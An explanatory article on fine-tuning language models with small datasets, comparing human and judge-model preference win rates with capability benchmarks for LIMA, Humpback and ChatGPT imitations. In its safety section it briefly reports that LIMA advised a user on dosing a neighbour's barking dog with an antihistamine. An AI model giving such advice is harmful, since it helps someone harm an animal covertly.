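# Chat preference tests and capability benchmarks for language models fine-tuned on small datasets

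## Fine-tuning on few examples and the two ways of scoring the result

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. In the early 2020s they often used tens of thousands of examples, and sometimes millions. In 2023 researchers at Meta AI and two American universities used 1,000, and people who compared the resulting model with the commercial assistants of the day quite often liked it at least as well. Models trained this way have tended to do worse on tests that check answers for correctness. Researchers have since disagreed about whether preference comparisons or correctness tests better measure what the extra training adds.

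The first stage of training is pre-training, in which the network processes a very large amount of raw text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists.

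Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of a prompt and a desired response. The objective need not change at all: Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned with the same one that had served for pre-training. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

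which makes the desired response more probable, token by token. A small-data tuned model is a base model that has had this treatment with roughly a hundred to a few thousand pairs.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples. In one, the prompt asks for an email inviting friends to a new book club. The response opens with "Here is an example email invitation for a book club" and then gives a subject line, a greeting with a blank for the friend's name, a few sentences about monthly meetings and a sign-off. A base model trained on web text has presumably already been trained on many invitations. The example adds a way of responding, which is to acknowledge the request, carry it out and then stop.

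### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues call the idea behind their experiment the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while "alignment teaches it ...". Pretraining text contains many kinds of writing, from forum arguments to lab reports, and a base model can produce all of them. On this view, tuning makes one kind the default. If alignment is largely a matter of style, then one could "sufficiently tune" a base model "with a rather small set of examples".

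"Alignment" here means getting a model to answer users the way they want. The word has a wider sense in AI safety, so *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses "adapted" instead.

The hypothesis remains a common starting point; *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a dominant perspective. But it combines three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

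Recent work mostly supports the claim that a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of limiting fine-tuning answers to what the base model already knew, using two open models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. Keeping only the statements that the base model could recall improved factual accuracy the most and largely preserved general abilities. Training on answers that go beyond the base model's knowledge apparently makes the tuned model more likely to invent things, rather than just adding the missing facts. These results provide little evidence about skills such as multi-step arithmetic, which the word "capabilities" also covers.

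Even if fine-tuning leaves a model's factual knowledge unchanged, it could still teach a procedure, such as checking each line of a calculation, which is neither a fact nor a format. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in similar terms, saying that style levels off after as few as 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving with more. The result from Becker and colleagues also counts slightly against the strict view that tuning teaches only format, since a model that has learned to assert what it cannot recall has learned something other than a format.

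The number of examples needed depends on what is being tested. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), small selected training sets raised scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full training set still scored higher on a test of following explicit instructions about length, keywords and layout. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if format were the part that takes few examples to learn.

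Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities", which nobody had defined. Supporters could therefore cite different facts as evidence: that few examples suffice, that tuning needs to change only a few weights, or that a good prompt works with no training at all. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that scores would stop rising early, and judged it incomplete when scores kept rising. But a capability could be latent in a base model and still take a lot of tuning to bring out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis without the disputed terms, using program length, the number of bits of code, data or weights needed to bring a given model to a given score.

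### Choosing the better answer, or checking it

In a preference evaluation, two models respond to the same prompt, and a rater who doesn't know which model wrote which response picks the better one or declares a tie. Zhou and colleagues told their raters to imagine that they had asked the question themselves, and gave them three options: A is significantly better, B is significantly better, or neither is. A language model given the same instructions, called a judge model, can replace the human rater.

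After a few hundred prompts, the experimenter calculates the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. The result depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 100 comparisons out of 300, ties 60 and loses 140. Its win rate is 33% if ties count as non-wins, 42% if they are excluded, 43% if each counts as half a win, and 53% if they count as wins. All these conventions are in use. *LIMA* adds ties to wins in its headline figures, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side.

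A win rate also measures only how a model compares with its opponents. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For fourteen pairs that voters met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Win rates alone would therefore not have shown that voters were finding more of the answers unacceptable, because they still ranked the models the same way.

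A capability benchmark has questions and answers that are fixed in advance. In one sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. A script extracts the final number from the model's written solution and compares it with the correct answer, 6. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Accuracy is the average score over all questions.

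One model might answer Beth's problem with a warm, well-organised paragraph that explains each step but mistakes two dozen for one dozen and arrives at 3 cookies each. Another might answer only "6". The benchmark scores the paragraph 0 and the bare answer 1. A rater who does the sum will probably choose the bare answer, but one who skims or likes to see working may well choose the paragraph. The benchmark scores only the final number, so it gives a bare "6" the same credit as a full explanation ending in 6, or a muddled one that reaches 6 by luck. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number.

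Answer keys can also be wrong. In another of their three printed sample problems, six people drink from 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which leaves 14. The printed solution counts three extra sodas as drunk and gives 11, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They estimate that such errors affect under 2% of the problems.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, print an exchange that shows the limits of both methods. They tested a base model, LLaMA-13B, and Vicuna-13B, which they had fine-tuned from it on conversations. Both models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, replying that the money supply grows. When asked how this affects daily life, the base model repeated itself, while Vicuna gave three developed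 examples. The paper uses the exchange to show that a test of the first answer alone misses this difference. The judge model, GPT-4, preferred Vicuna's answer and called it accurate. But Vicuna's first example has the bond purchases raising mortgage rates, whereas the textbook effect is to lower them.

### The tests that recur

Four of the tests in this literature check answers against a key, a program or a rule:

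- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%.
- GSM8K is the set of school word problems from Cobbe and colleagues; *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the standard split as 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.
- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has 164 hand-written Python tasks, and a solution counts if it passes the task's unit tests (short checks that run the code on known inputs).
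- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.

The other four rest on the opinion of a person or a judge model:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions; the judge model compares two answers or grades a single one.
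- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, a judge model estimates the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate, so there are no ties to count.
- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult prompts taken from real users. A judge model rates each answer against a baseline's on a five-point scale, once in each order.
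- Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe, is a public website where visitors write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models, with buttons for a tie and for "both are bad".

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared. The Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that model m beats model m′ as 1/(1 + exp(ξₘ′ − ξₘ)), where ξₘ is the fitted strength of model m. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point gap means the higher-rated model has odds of about 10 to 1 of winning.

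IFEval counts as a capability benchmark here because a program scores it, but the program checks only the form of a reply. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a word limit, and a reply that names the wrong person passes if it stays within the limit. A high score on a capability benchmark therefore does not always show knowledge.

### Examples in the prompt

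Researchers can test a model on a benchmark zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, or few-shot, with several solved examples before the question. Neither method changes the model's weights. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues opened each prompt with a line naming the subject, added up to five questions with their answers, then put the test question and the word "Answer:". They took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability.

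A base model can score much higher few-shot than zero-shot, because the solved examples in the prompt show it what kind of answer is expected. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored about 37.7% on MMLU zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot. How much fine-tuning appears to help therefore depends partly on which score is the baseline.

### Sampling error

Any score on a finite set of questions carries some luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If each answer scores 0 or 1, a model with a share p of correct answers on n independent questions has a standard error of

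√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% margin of 1.96 times that. At a score of 50%, where the error is largest, the margin is about 5.7 points on 300 items, 2.7 on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 7.7 on the 164 tasks of HumanEval. The formula applies to win rates too, though it comes out somewhat too wide where ties count as half.

Comparing two models takes more care because both scores are uncertain. If two scores near 50% on GSM8K are treated as independent, the margin on their difference is 3.8 points. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question instead, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the margin to 2.7 points. With 300 questions, the two margins are 8 and 5.7 points. With a test that small, researchers can easily miss a real gain of four or five points and report a plateau, the point after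 which more training examples no longer measurably raise the score.

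## LIMA's 1,000 examples judged by preference

To test the superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues put most of their effort into choosing a small set of good examples, then fine-tuned LLaMa 65B on them using only the ordinary supervised loss. Meta had released this 65-billion-parameter base model earlier in 2023. The fine-tuned model was named LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". It was trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage that makers of commercial assistants usually added to train a model to produce answers that raters prefer.

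### The examples and the training

Three quarters of the examples came from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. The researchers wrote another 200. They took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, one example per task.

LIMA sought varied prompts and uniform responses. From Stack Exchange, it selected highly rated questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. A program then removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and those that used the first person or mentioned other answers. In the examples they wrote themselves, the researchers usually acknowledged the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that this consistency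 helped.

LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples. Going by the average lengths that Zhou and colleagues give, they make up nearly half of the tokens, and the researchers' own examples make up about a tenth.

Training went through the data 15 times. The model gradually got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, which is normally a sign of overfitting (memorising training examples at the expense of new ones), but a judge model rated its responses as improving. Because prediction loss could not be used to decide when to stop, the researchers picked a saved copy of the model by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes, using its responses to 50 development prompts. This is a sensible way to choose an assistant, but it means human judgement of the answers had already shaped the model before the preference test began.

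The 300 test prompts weren't entirely independent of the training data either. One group of researchers wrote training and development prompts, a second group wrote 230 of the test prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had a lot of contact beforehand and came to share some assumptions. LIMA may therefore have done better on these prompts than it would have on strangers' questions.

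### The comparison with five other models

Each model gave one response to each test prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's, choosing "neither" unless one was significantly better. The other models were Alpaca 65B (LIMA's base model, fine-tuned by Zhou and colleagues on 52,000 examples), OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, all in their April 2023 versions, which their developers have long since replaced.

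| Opponent | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | Wins plus ties | Win rate with ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |

The paper's abstract reports LIMA's wins plus ties against GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003. LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equivalent or preferred to LIMA's in 82% of cases. The two figures sum to 125% because both include the ties. "Equivalent" is also too strong a word for these ties, since a worker who slightly preferred GPT-4's answer would have had to choose "neither".

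With 300 prompts, the 95% margin on the 43% is 5.6 points, giving a range of roughly 37% to 49%. Strict wins against GPT-4 come to 18%, plus or minus 4.3 points. LIMA beat DaVinci003 by 9 points and lost to Bard by 9 points, but the margin on each gap is about 10 points, so the test doesn't reliably show which model was better in either case. The losses to Claude and GPT-4 and the win over Alpaca are far too large for sampling error to explain. All of these margins treat the prompts as a random sample of what users ask, which is a questionable assumption because the researchers wrote most of the prompts themselves.

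Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between raters on 50 shared comparisons. Two raters scored one point if they gave the same verdict, half a point if only one of them declared a tie, and zero if they chose opposite winners. Agreement was 82% between crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and the researchers, and 78% between the researchers. Two people choosing at random among the three options would average 56%, so the raters were somewhat more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which seems decent for a matter of taste. With only 50 comparisons, the differences between the three agreement rates are too small to be meaningful.

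"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also repeats the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, which agreed with the human raters 78% to 79% of the time. The order of the opponents was nearly the same, but the gaps were often wider. GPT-4 preferred LIMA to DaVinci003 in 54% of cases and DaVinci003 to LIMA in 23%. It rated LIMA's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in only 34% of cases, compared with 43% for human raters.

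It is hard to tell from most of these comparisons what fine-tuning adds, because the opponents had different base models. LIMA's losses to GPT-4 could come from weaker pre-training, lighter tuning or both. Only Alpaca had the same base model, and LIMA clearly did better than Alpaca with far fewer examples. But an OpenAI model had generated Alpaca's training answers, while the researchers had carefully picked or written LIMA's. The result shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 worse ones, but not how a model trained on 52,000 good ones would have done.

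Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They judged that 88% met the prompt's requirements, including 50% that they rated excellent, and that the other 12% failed. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training data contained examples in a related format. They therefore added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the remaining 7, and rated 45% of those 20 responses excellent and 20% failures. The difference between six failures out of 50 and four out of 20 is too small to show whether LIMA did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

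### Up to 16 times more Stack Exchange data

LIMA and Alpaca differ in both the quality and the number of their training examples. To separate these two effects, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller LLaMa 7B on various datasets. They sampled five responses to each test prompt and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to grade each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

With 2,000 examples, the average grade was 3.83 for filtered Stack Exchange data, 3.33 for unfiltered Stack Exchange data and 3.49 for wikiHow data. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between wikiHow and filtered Stack Exchange to wikiHow's lack of variety, since every prompt is a "how to" question, though they accept that the two sources differ in other ways too. When they increased the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000, the grade stayed about the same.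 This is the paper's main evidence that quantity alone doesn't help.

A flat line is informative only if the measure would have gone up when the model improved. The grader received the prompt, the response and a description of each grade, with no reference answer:

- Grades 1 and 2 are for responses that are irrelevant or only partly answer the question.
- Grade 3 is for a clear and complete answer that may lack detail.
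- Grade 4 adds the detail, but allows some repetition.
- Grade 5 adds insight, but the response is poorly organised.
- Grade 6 requires a logical order and the explicit use of "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists".

None of the six descriptions mentions whether the answer is correct. Suppose training on 32,000 Stack Exchange answers had taught the model to solve more physics problems. Its grade would have risen only if GPT-3.5 had noticed the errors in the weaker model's answers and judged those answers less helpful. A wrong derivation written confidently in numbered steps fits the description of a 6 quite well. The scale could detect gains in relevance, thoroughness or tidiness, but it would probably have missed many gains in accuracy.

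The grader appears to have rewarded more than layout. It scored the model trained on Stack Exchange higher than the one trained on wikiHow, although wikiHow articles are long and full of numbered parts and bullet points. The averages also lie between 3.3 and 3.9, where the scale's descriptions are mostly about detail, and the rule about bullet points affects only the very best responses. The half-point gain from filtering shows that the scale could register a real difference, though some of that gain may be due to length, since the filter removed every answer under 1,200 characters.

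Sampling error also limits the test. If the average grades of the 300 prompts had a standard deviation of 1, two models would need to differ by about 0.16 points for the difference to be detectable, so several small gains could be missed.

The experiment also starts at 2,000 examples, because tuning the 7B model was less stable with 1,000, and all the extra data came from Stack Exchange. It supports only the claim that adding more Stack Exchange answers did not raise GPT-3.5's helpfulness ratings of a 7B model's responses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that improvement depends on the diversity of prompts as well as on quality, and say only that more examples "might not" help.

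### Thirty conversations and six layouts

Two smaller experiments had much larger effects, and both added examples of a kind that the training data lacked.

LIMA's 1,000 examples each paired one prompt with one response. In ten live conversations, the model could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. One conversation opened with a prompt casting the model as a scientist with a new time machine. It wrote that it would watch the Apollo 11 landing, and when asked to turn this into an essay, it mostly repeated its first answer.

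Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations, 10 of their own and 20 edited from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. The new model was significantly better in seven comparisons of whole conversations and tied in three.

Turns in the same conversation aren't independent, and ten conversations is a small sample, but a drop from 15 failures to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence for their hypothesis, since 30 examples seem too few to teach a model how to hold a conversation, rather than prompt it to use an ability it already had. That seems right for conversational form, but the result is weaker evidence about content. In the Apollo conversation, the original model eventually wrote a fuller essay in which Buzz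 Aldrin steps onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although it had credited Armstrong with the first step a few messages earlier. The grades for turns don't separate this kind of error from a failure to do what the user asked.

An early version of LIMA, trained on 994 examples, often ignored instructions about the structure of an answer. Asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named parts, it wrote a plausible plan with different parts. In the other experiment, the researchers added six training examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with three required headings. The resulting model used the five headings requested for the marketing plan, even though its training data contained no marketing plans.

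The evidence here is a few test questions and two printed pairs of answers, with no score. It shows that six examples can bring out a behaviour, but not how reliably the model follows such instructions. Both experiments also complicate the slogan "less is more". A thousand examples had left two obvious gaps, and more data closed them because the new examples differed from the original ones.

### The missing benchmark scores

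LIMA's paper contains no scores on capability benchmarks. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, posted soon afterwards on LessWrong, a discussion site with a large AI safety readership, makes this its main complaint. It argues that users care about whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write Python code that meets a specification, and that asking people which answer they prefer is a poor proxy for this. Running benchmarks would also have been much cheaper than hiring raters. The post's author checked the whole bibliography to make sure that there were no benchmarks.

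The post also objects to adding ties to wins. It estimates the results if every rater had been forced to choose, assuming that strength of preference follows a bell curve and that ties fall near the middle. On this estimate, LIMA beats GPT-4 29% of the time, Claude 34%, Bard 45%, DaVinci003 54% and Alpaca 64%. Counting each tie as half a win gives almost the same numbers. The objection to the headline claim is fair, though the paper reports wins, ties and losses separately. The paper's abstract in the NeurIPS 2023 conference proceedings kept the original wording.

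A third complaint concerns safety. LIMA's training data included 13 harmful or hostile prompts with responses that fully or partly refused. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In one failure, a user whose neighbour's dog barks at night asks what to slip into its food, and LIMA recommends an antihistamine and explains the dose. As *MetaAI* points out, the researchers never gave these prompts to the other models, so nobody can tell whether 80% was good for the time. The post adds that RLHF is meant to prevent rare bad answers, and that an assistant could win most comparisons while abusing one user in ten. Win rates do have this limitation, because they average over prompts and can hide a small number of terrible responses.

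Commenters on the post defended the paper. One thought human evaluation was generally better than most benchmarks, because models may have seen the test questions during training and many benchmarks are badly made. The same commenter found it impressive to compete at all with GPT-4, the best model available at the time. Another replied that MMLU, one of the benchmarks the post had asked for, measures capabilities that alignment training is very unlikely to improve. The post's author agreed that MMLU is not an alignment test, and said it was only an example of using the standard test for whatever one wants to measure.

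The point about MMLU is probably the best defense of LIMA. If fine-tuning adds almost no knowledge, a lightly tuned LLaMa and a heavily tuned one should get similar MMLU scores, so a missing score doesn't count against the lightly tuned one. But the omission is also more regrettable for this reason, because similar scores would have been direct evidence for the hypothesis, and Zhou and colleagues already had both LIMA and Alpaca on the same base model. The defense is also weaker for mathematics and programming, where further tuning could plausibly teach a procedure. Others soon ran the missing tests. *LIMIT* (Jha et al., 2023) found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good results on both kinds of evaluation, while work in 2024 found that benchmark accuracy kept rising with more data.

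### Win rates with more good data

Within three months of LIMA, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that preference win rates did not level off after a thousand or so good examples. This contradicted LIMA on the narrower question of preference, which the criticisms above leave open. The two papers had five authors in common, out of eight on the later one. Li, Yu and colleagues were looking for a way to get many more good examples without paying people to write them.

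Their method starts with existing web text and generates prompts to match. They first trained a model on 3,200 human-written pairs of prompts and responses to predict the prompt from the response. They then used it to generate a prompt that each of 502,000 web passages might answer. For a passage about diamond cuts, for example, it produced a request to list the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era. A second model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs to predict the response from the prompt, graded each new pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the best. They trained a better model on these and the original pairs, then used it to grade the new pairs again, which put 41,821 in the top category. They called the final model Humpback.

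Li and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMa 7B on growing amounts of data and measured its win rate against DaVinci003, with GPT-4 as the judge. They do not say how they counted ties. Adding ungraded pairs brought no improvement, but the win rate kept rising as they added top-graded pairs. They call this "a contrasting observation" to the superficial alignment hypothesis. In a further test, neither the 7B nor the 65B model had levelled off at 40,000 examples.

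To compare datasets, they fitted the win rate w to the formula

w = α log N + C,

where N is the number of examples and α measures how much each doubling of the data adds. Humpback's data had an α of 6.95, the human-written Open Assistant data 4.43, LIMA's 2.86 and Alpaca's 1.99. Whatever the base of the logarithm, a doubling of Humpback's data was worth about 2.4 times as much as a doubling of LIMA's. The figure for LIMA is shaky, however. Its dataset has only 1,000 examples and the experiment used sizes of 100, 800, 1,600 and upwards, so the slope can rest on only two or three points, all of them at or below 1,000.

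The gap was large among the full-size models, which were built on LLaMa 65B. On AlpacaEval, LIMA won 62.70% of comparisons with DaVinci003. Guanaco, tuned on 9,000 examples, won 71.80%, and Humpback, tuned on about 45,000, won 83.71%. Each figure has a sampling error of around three percentage points. Human raters also preferred Humpback to LIMA.

These results suggest that tuning can probably raise win rates beyond what 1,000 examples achieve, but the number of examples wasn't the only thing that changed. Training lasted longer on the larger datasets. According to the published settings, the model processed 240 examples at the smallest size and 51,200 at the largest, counting repeats. The web passages averaged about 1,660 characters, compared with 1,070 for the seed responses, and judge models tend to favour long answers. The web data alone did no better than the same amount of seed data.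 The large gains came from combining the two, which suggests that variety mattered, as Zhou and colleagues had argued.

Quality and variety seem to reconcile the two papers' findings. More recent studies with newer models suggest the same. *The Harder The Better* (2025) compared models tuned on small selected datasets with models tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the models tuned on selected data won more than half of the comparisons for every selection method and model size. Alpaca is noisy, so this mainly confirms that weak examples can do harm. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) found that models tuned on some instruction datasets did worse on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard than models tuned on others of similar or smaller size. It concluded that enlarging a dataset doesn't necessarily help, especially on harder prompts. Neither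 study shows that win rates stop rising when the added examples are good and new.

A higher win rate does not necessarily mean more correct answers, and Humpback's results on other tests were less impressive. On MMLU, Humpback 65B scored 59.0% zero-shot, compared with 54.8% for the base model, but the base model reached 63.4% when the prompt included five solved examples. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, tuning lowered the score from 82.8% to 78.9%.

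Li and colleagues also include a word problem to illustrate how the added data improved mathematical reasoning. Jeff jogs twice round a three-mile course, taking 20 minutes and then 25. The problem asks for his average speed, which is 8 miles per hour. The model tuned only on the seed data counted one lap instead of two and answered 4. The model with the added data correctly worked out that he had run 6 miles in 45 minutes and set out its steps neatly, but answered 13.33.

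## Imitations of ChatGPT that pleased raters without gaining knowledge

Many of the open chat models of early 2023 were imitations, freely available base models fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT or another commercial model. Alpaca and Vicuna were both imitations, and Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Some people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage. To check this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They asked people to compare the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's. They also ran benchmarks, which the LIMA paper had not done.

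### Approval from raters, flat benchmark scores

The study used base models of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The imitation data ranged from 0.3 million tokens, less than half the size of LIMA's dataset, to 150 million, 200 times its size. Most of the data came from ShareGPT, a website where ChatGPT users post their conversations, which supplied about 50,000 of them. The rest were 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord.

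In blind comparisons, 71 crowd workers rated an imitation's answers against ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority rating counted. They judged about 70% of the 13B imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, with a sampling margin of 5.6 points. Like LIMA's headline figure, the 70% includes ties as well as wins, and the paper gives no separate figure for ties. The ratings levelled off quickly as the amount of imitation data grew. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trend but favoured ChatGPT somewhat more.

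The benchmarks were MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt, HumanEval with none, and Natural Questions with three. Natural Questions asks for the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, such as who sang a song or when a film came out, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the key. A conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added GSM8K. On all four, training on more conversations left accuracy roughly flat or lowered it. Gudibande and colleagues plot most of these scores without printing the values. For scale, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the untuned 13B model scored 46.9% on MMLU with five examples and 15.8% on HumanEval with none.

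Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, steadily raising both the imitations' benchmark scores and GPT-4's ratings of them. Pre-training alone produces similar gaps between model sizes. In Touvron and colleagues' tests, untuned LLaMA scored 35.1% on MMLU at 7B parameters and 63.4% at 65B. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that open developers should work on better base models rather than on more imitation data.

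That advice seems right as far as capabilities go, but the experiment compares effects without accounting for compute. Pre-training LLaMA 13B took about 135,000 GPU-hours, and one pass through 150 million tokens of chat takes a tiny fraction of that. GPT-2, the smallest model, dates from 2019 and differs from LLaMA in more than size, so including it exaggerates the effect of size alone. The researchers acknowledge that they used size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model.

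To explain why raters were so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitations matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after fine-tuning on 20 million tokens of imitation data and to 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone to be authoritative in 57% of answers before fine-tuning and 99% after 20 million tokens. The match on lists kept improving after the ratings had levelled off, so raters were probably not rewarding lists alone.

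One published pair of answers shows how style can hide errors. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for training by trial and error. ChatGPT's mostly correct answer explains that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and makes training more stable. The imitation's answer has the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. But it wrongly describes standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers marked the whole answer as inaccurate.

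### Data that resemble the test

One kind of imitation data did raise a benchmark score. The researchers started with ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style, with answers of a few words. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs alone. The table compares the fine-tuned models' scores with those Touvron and colleagues got from the untuned models with five solved examples in the prompt.

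| Accuracy on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17% | 20% |
| Tuned on varied ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Tuned on 6,000 similar questions | 22% | 27% |
| Untuned, five examples in the prompt | 22.0% | 28.1% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. That means training on the 6,000 questions closed almost two thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT, while training on the much larger set of conversations widened it.

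It is less clear that the 6,000 questions taught the model any facts. Five examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the score by about as much. Most likely, the model already knew the facts, and both methods got it to give the short answers that the key requires. The drop after training on conversations doesn't prove that the model forgot anything either, because a model that has learned to answer in full sentences can lose the point for a correct name. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to a tension between conversational training data and the form of the benchmarks.

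The conference version also tested the models on summarising news articles, scoring each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary. Training on the conversations raised the 7B model's score from 22.1 to 28.7, nearly as high as the 29.2 it reached after training on ChatGPT's summaries of other texts. The 13B model gained 3.4 points from the conversations and 6.3 from the summaries. The article supplies the facts in this task, so summarising depends less on stored knowledge than answering Natural Questions does.

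In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on twelve public instruction datasets, one at a time, and found that the effect varied greatly by dataset. A set of 20,000 coding exercises raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved within ten attempts from 28.6% to 34.2%, and a set with worked reasoning raised the GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.0%. Most datasets lowered the score on a test of questions in eleven languages, which the researchers attributed to the lack of non-English text in the training data.

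Their results also conflict with the claim that training on ChatGPT conversations doesn't improve benchmark scores. Training on ShareGPT raised MMLU from 42.3% to 49.3%, GSM8K from 14.5% to 27.0% and HumanEval from 28.6% to 34.1%. The MMLU gain is partly due to a low baseline, because Wang and colleagues gave no examples in the prompt. The untuned model scores 46.9% with five examples, and the gain over that score is only 2.4 points. The GSM8K gain is harder to attribute to prompting, since both the tuned and the untuned model had eight worked examples. The two teams used different training mixtures and settings, and neither paper identifies which difference explains the conflicting results.

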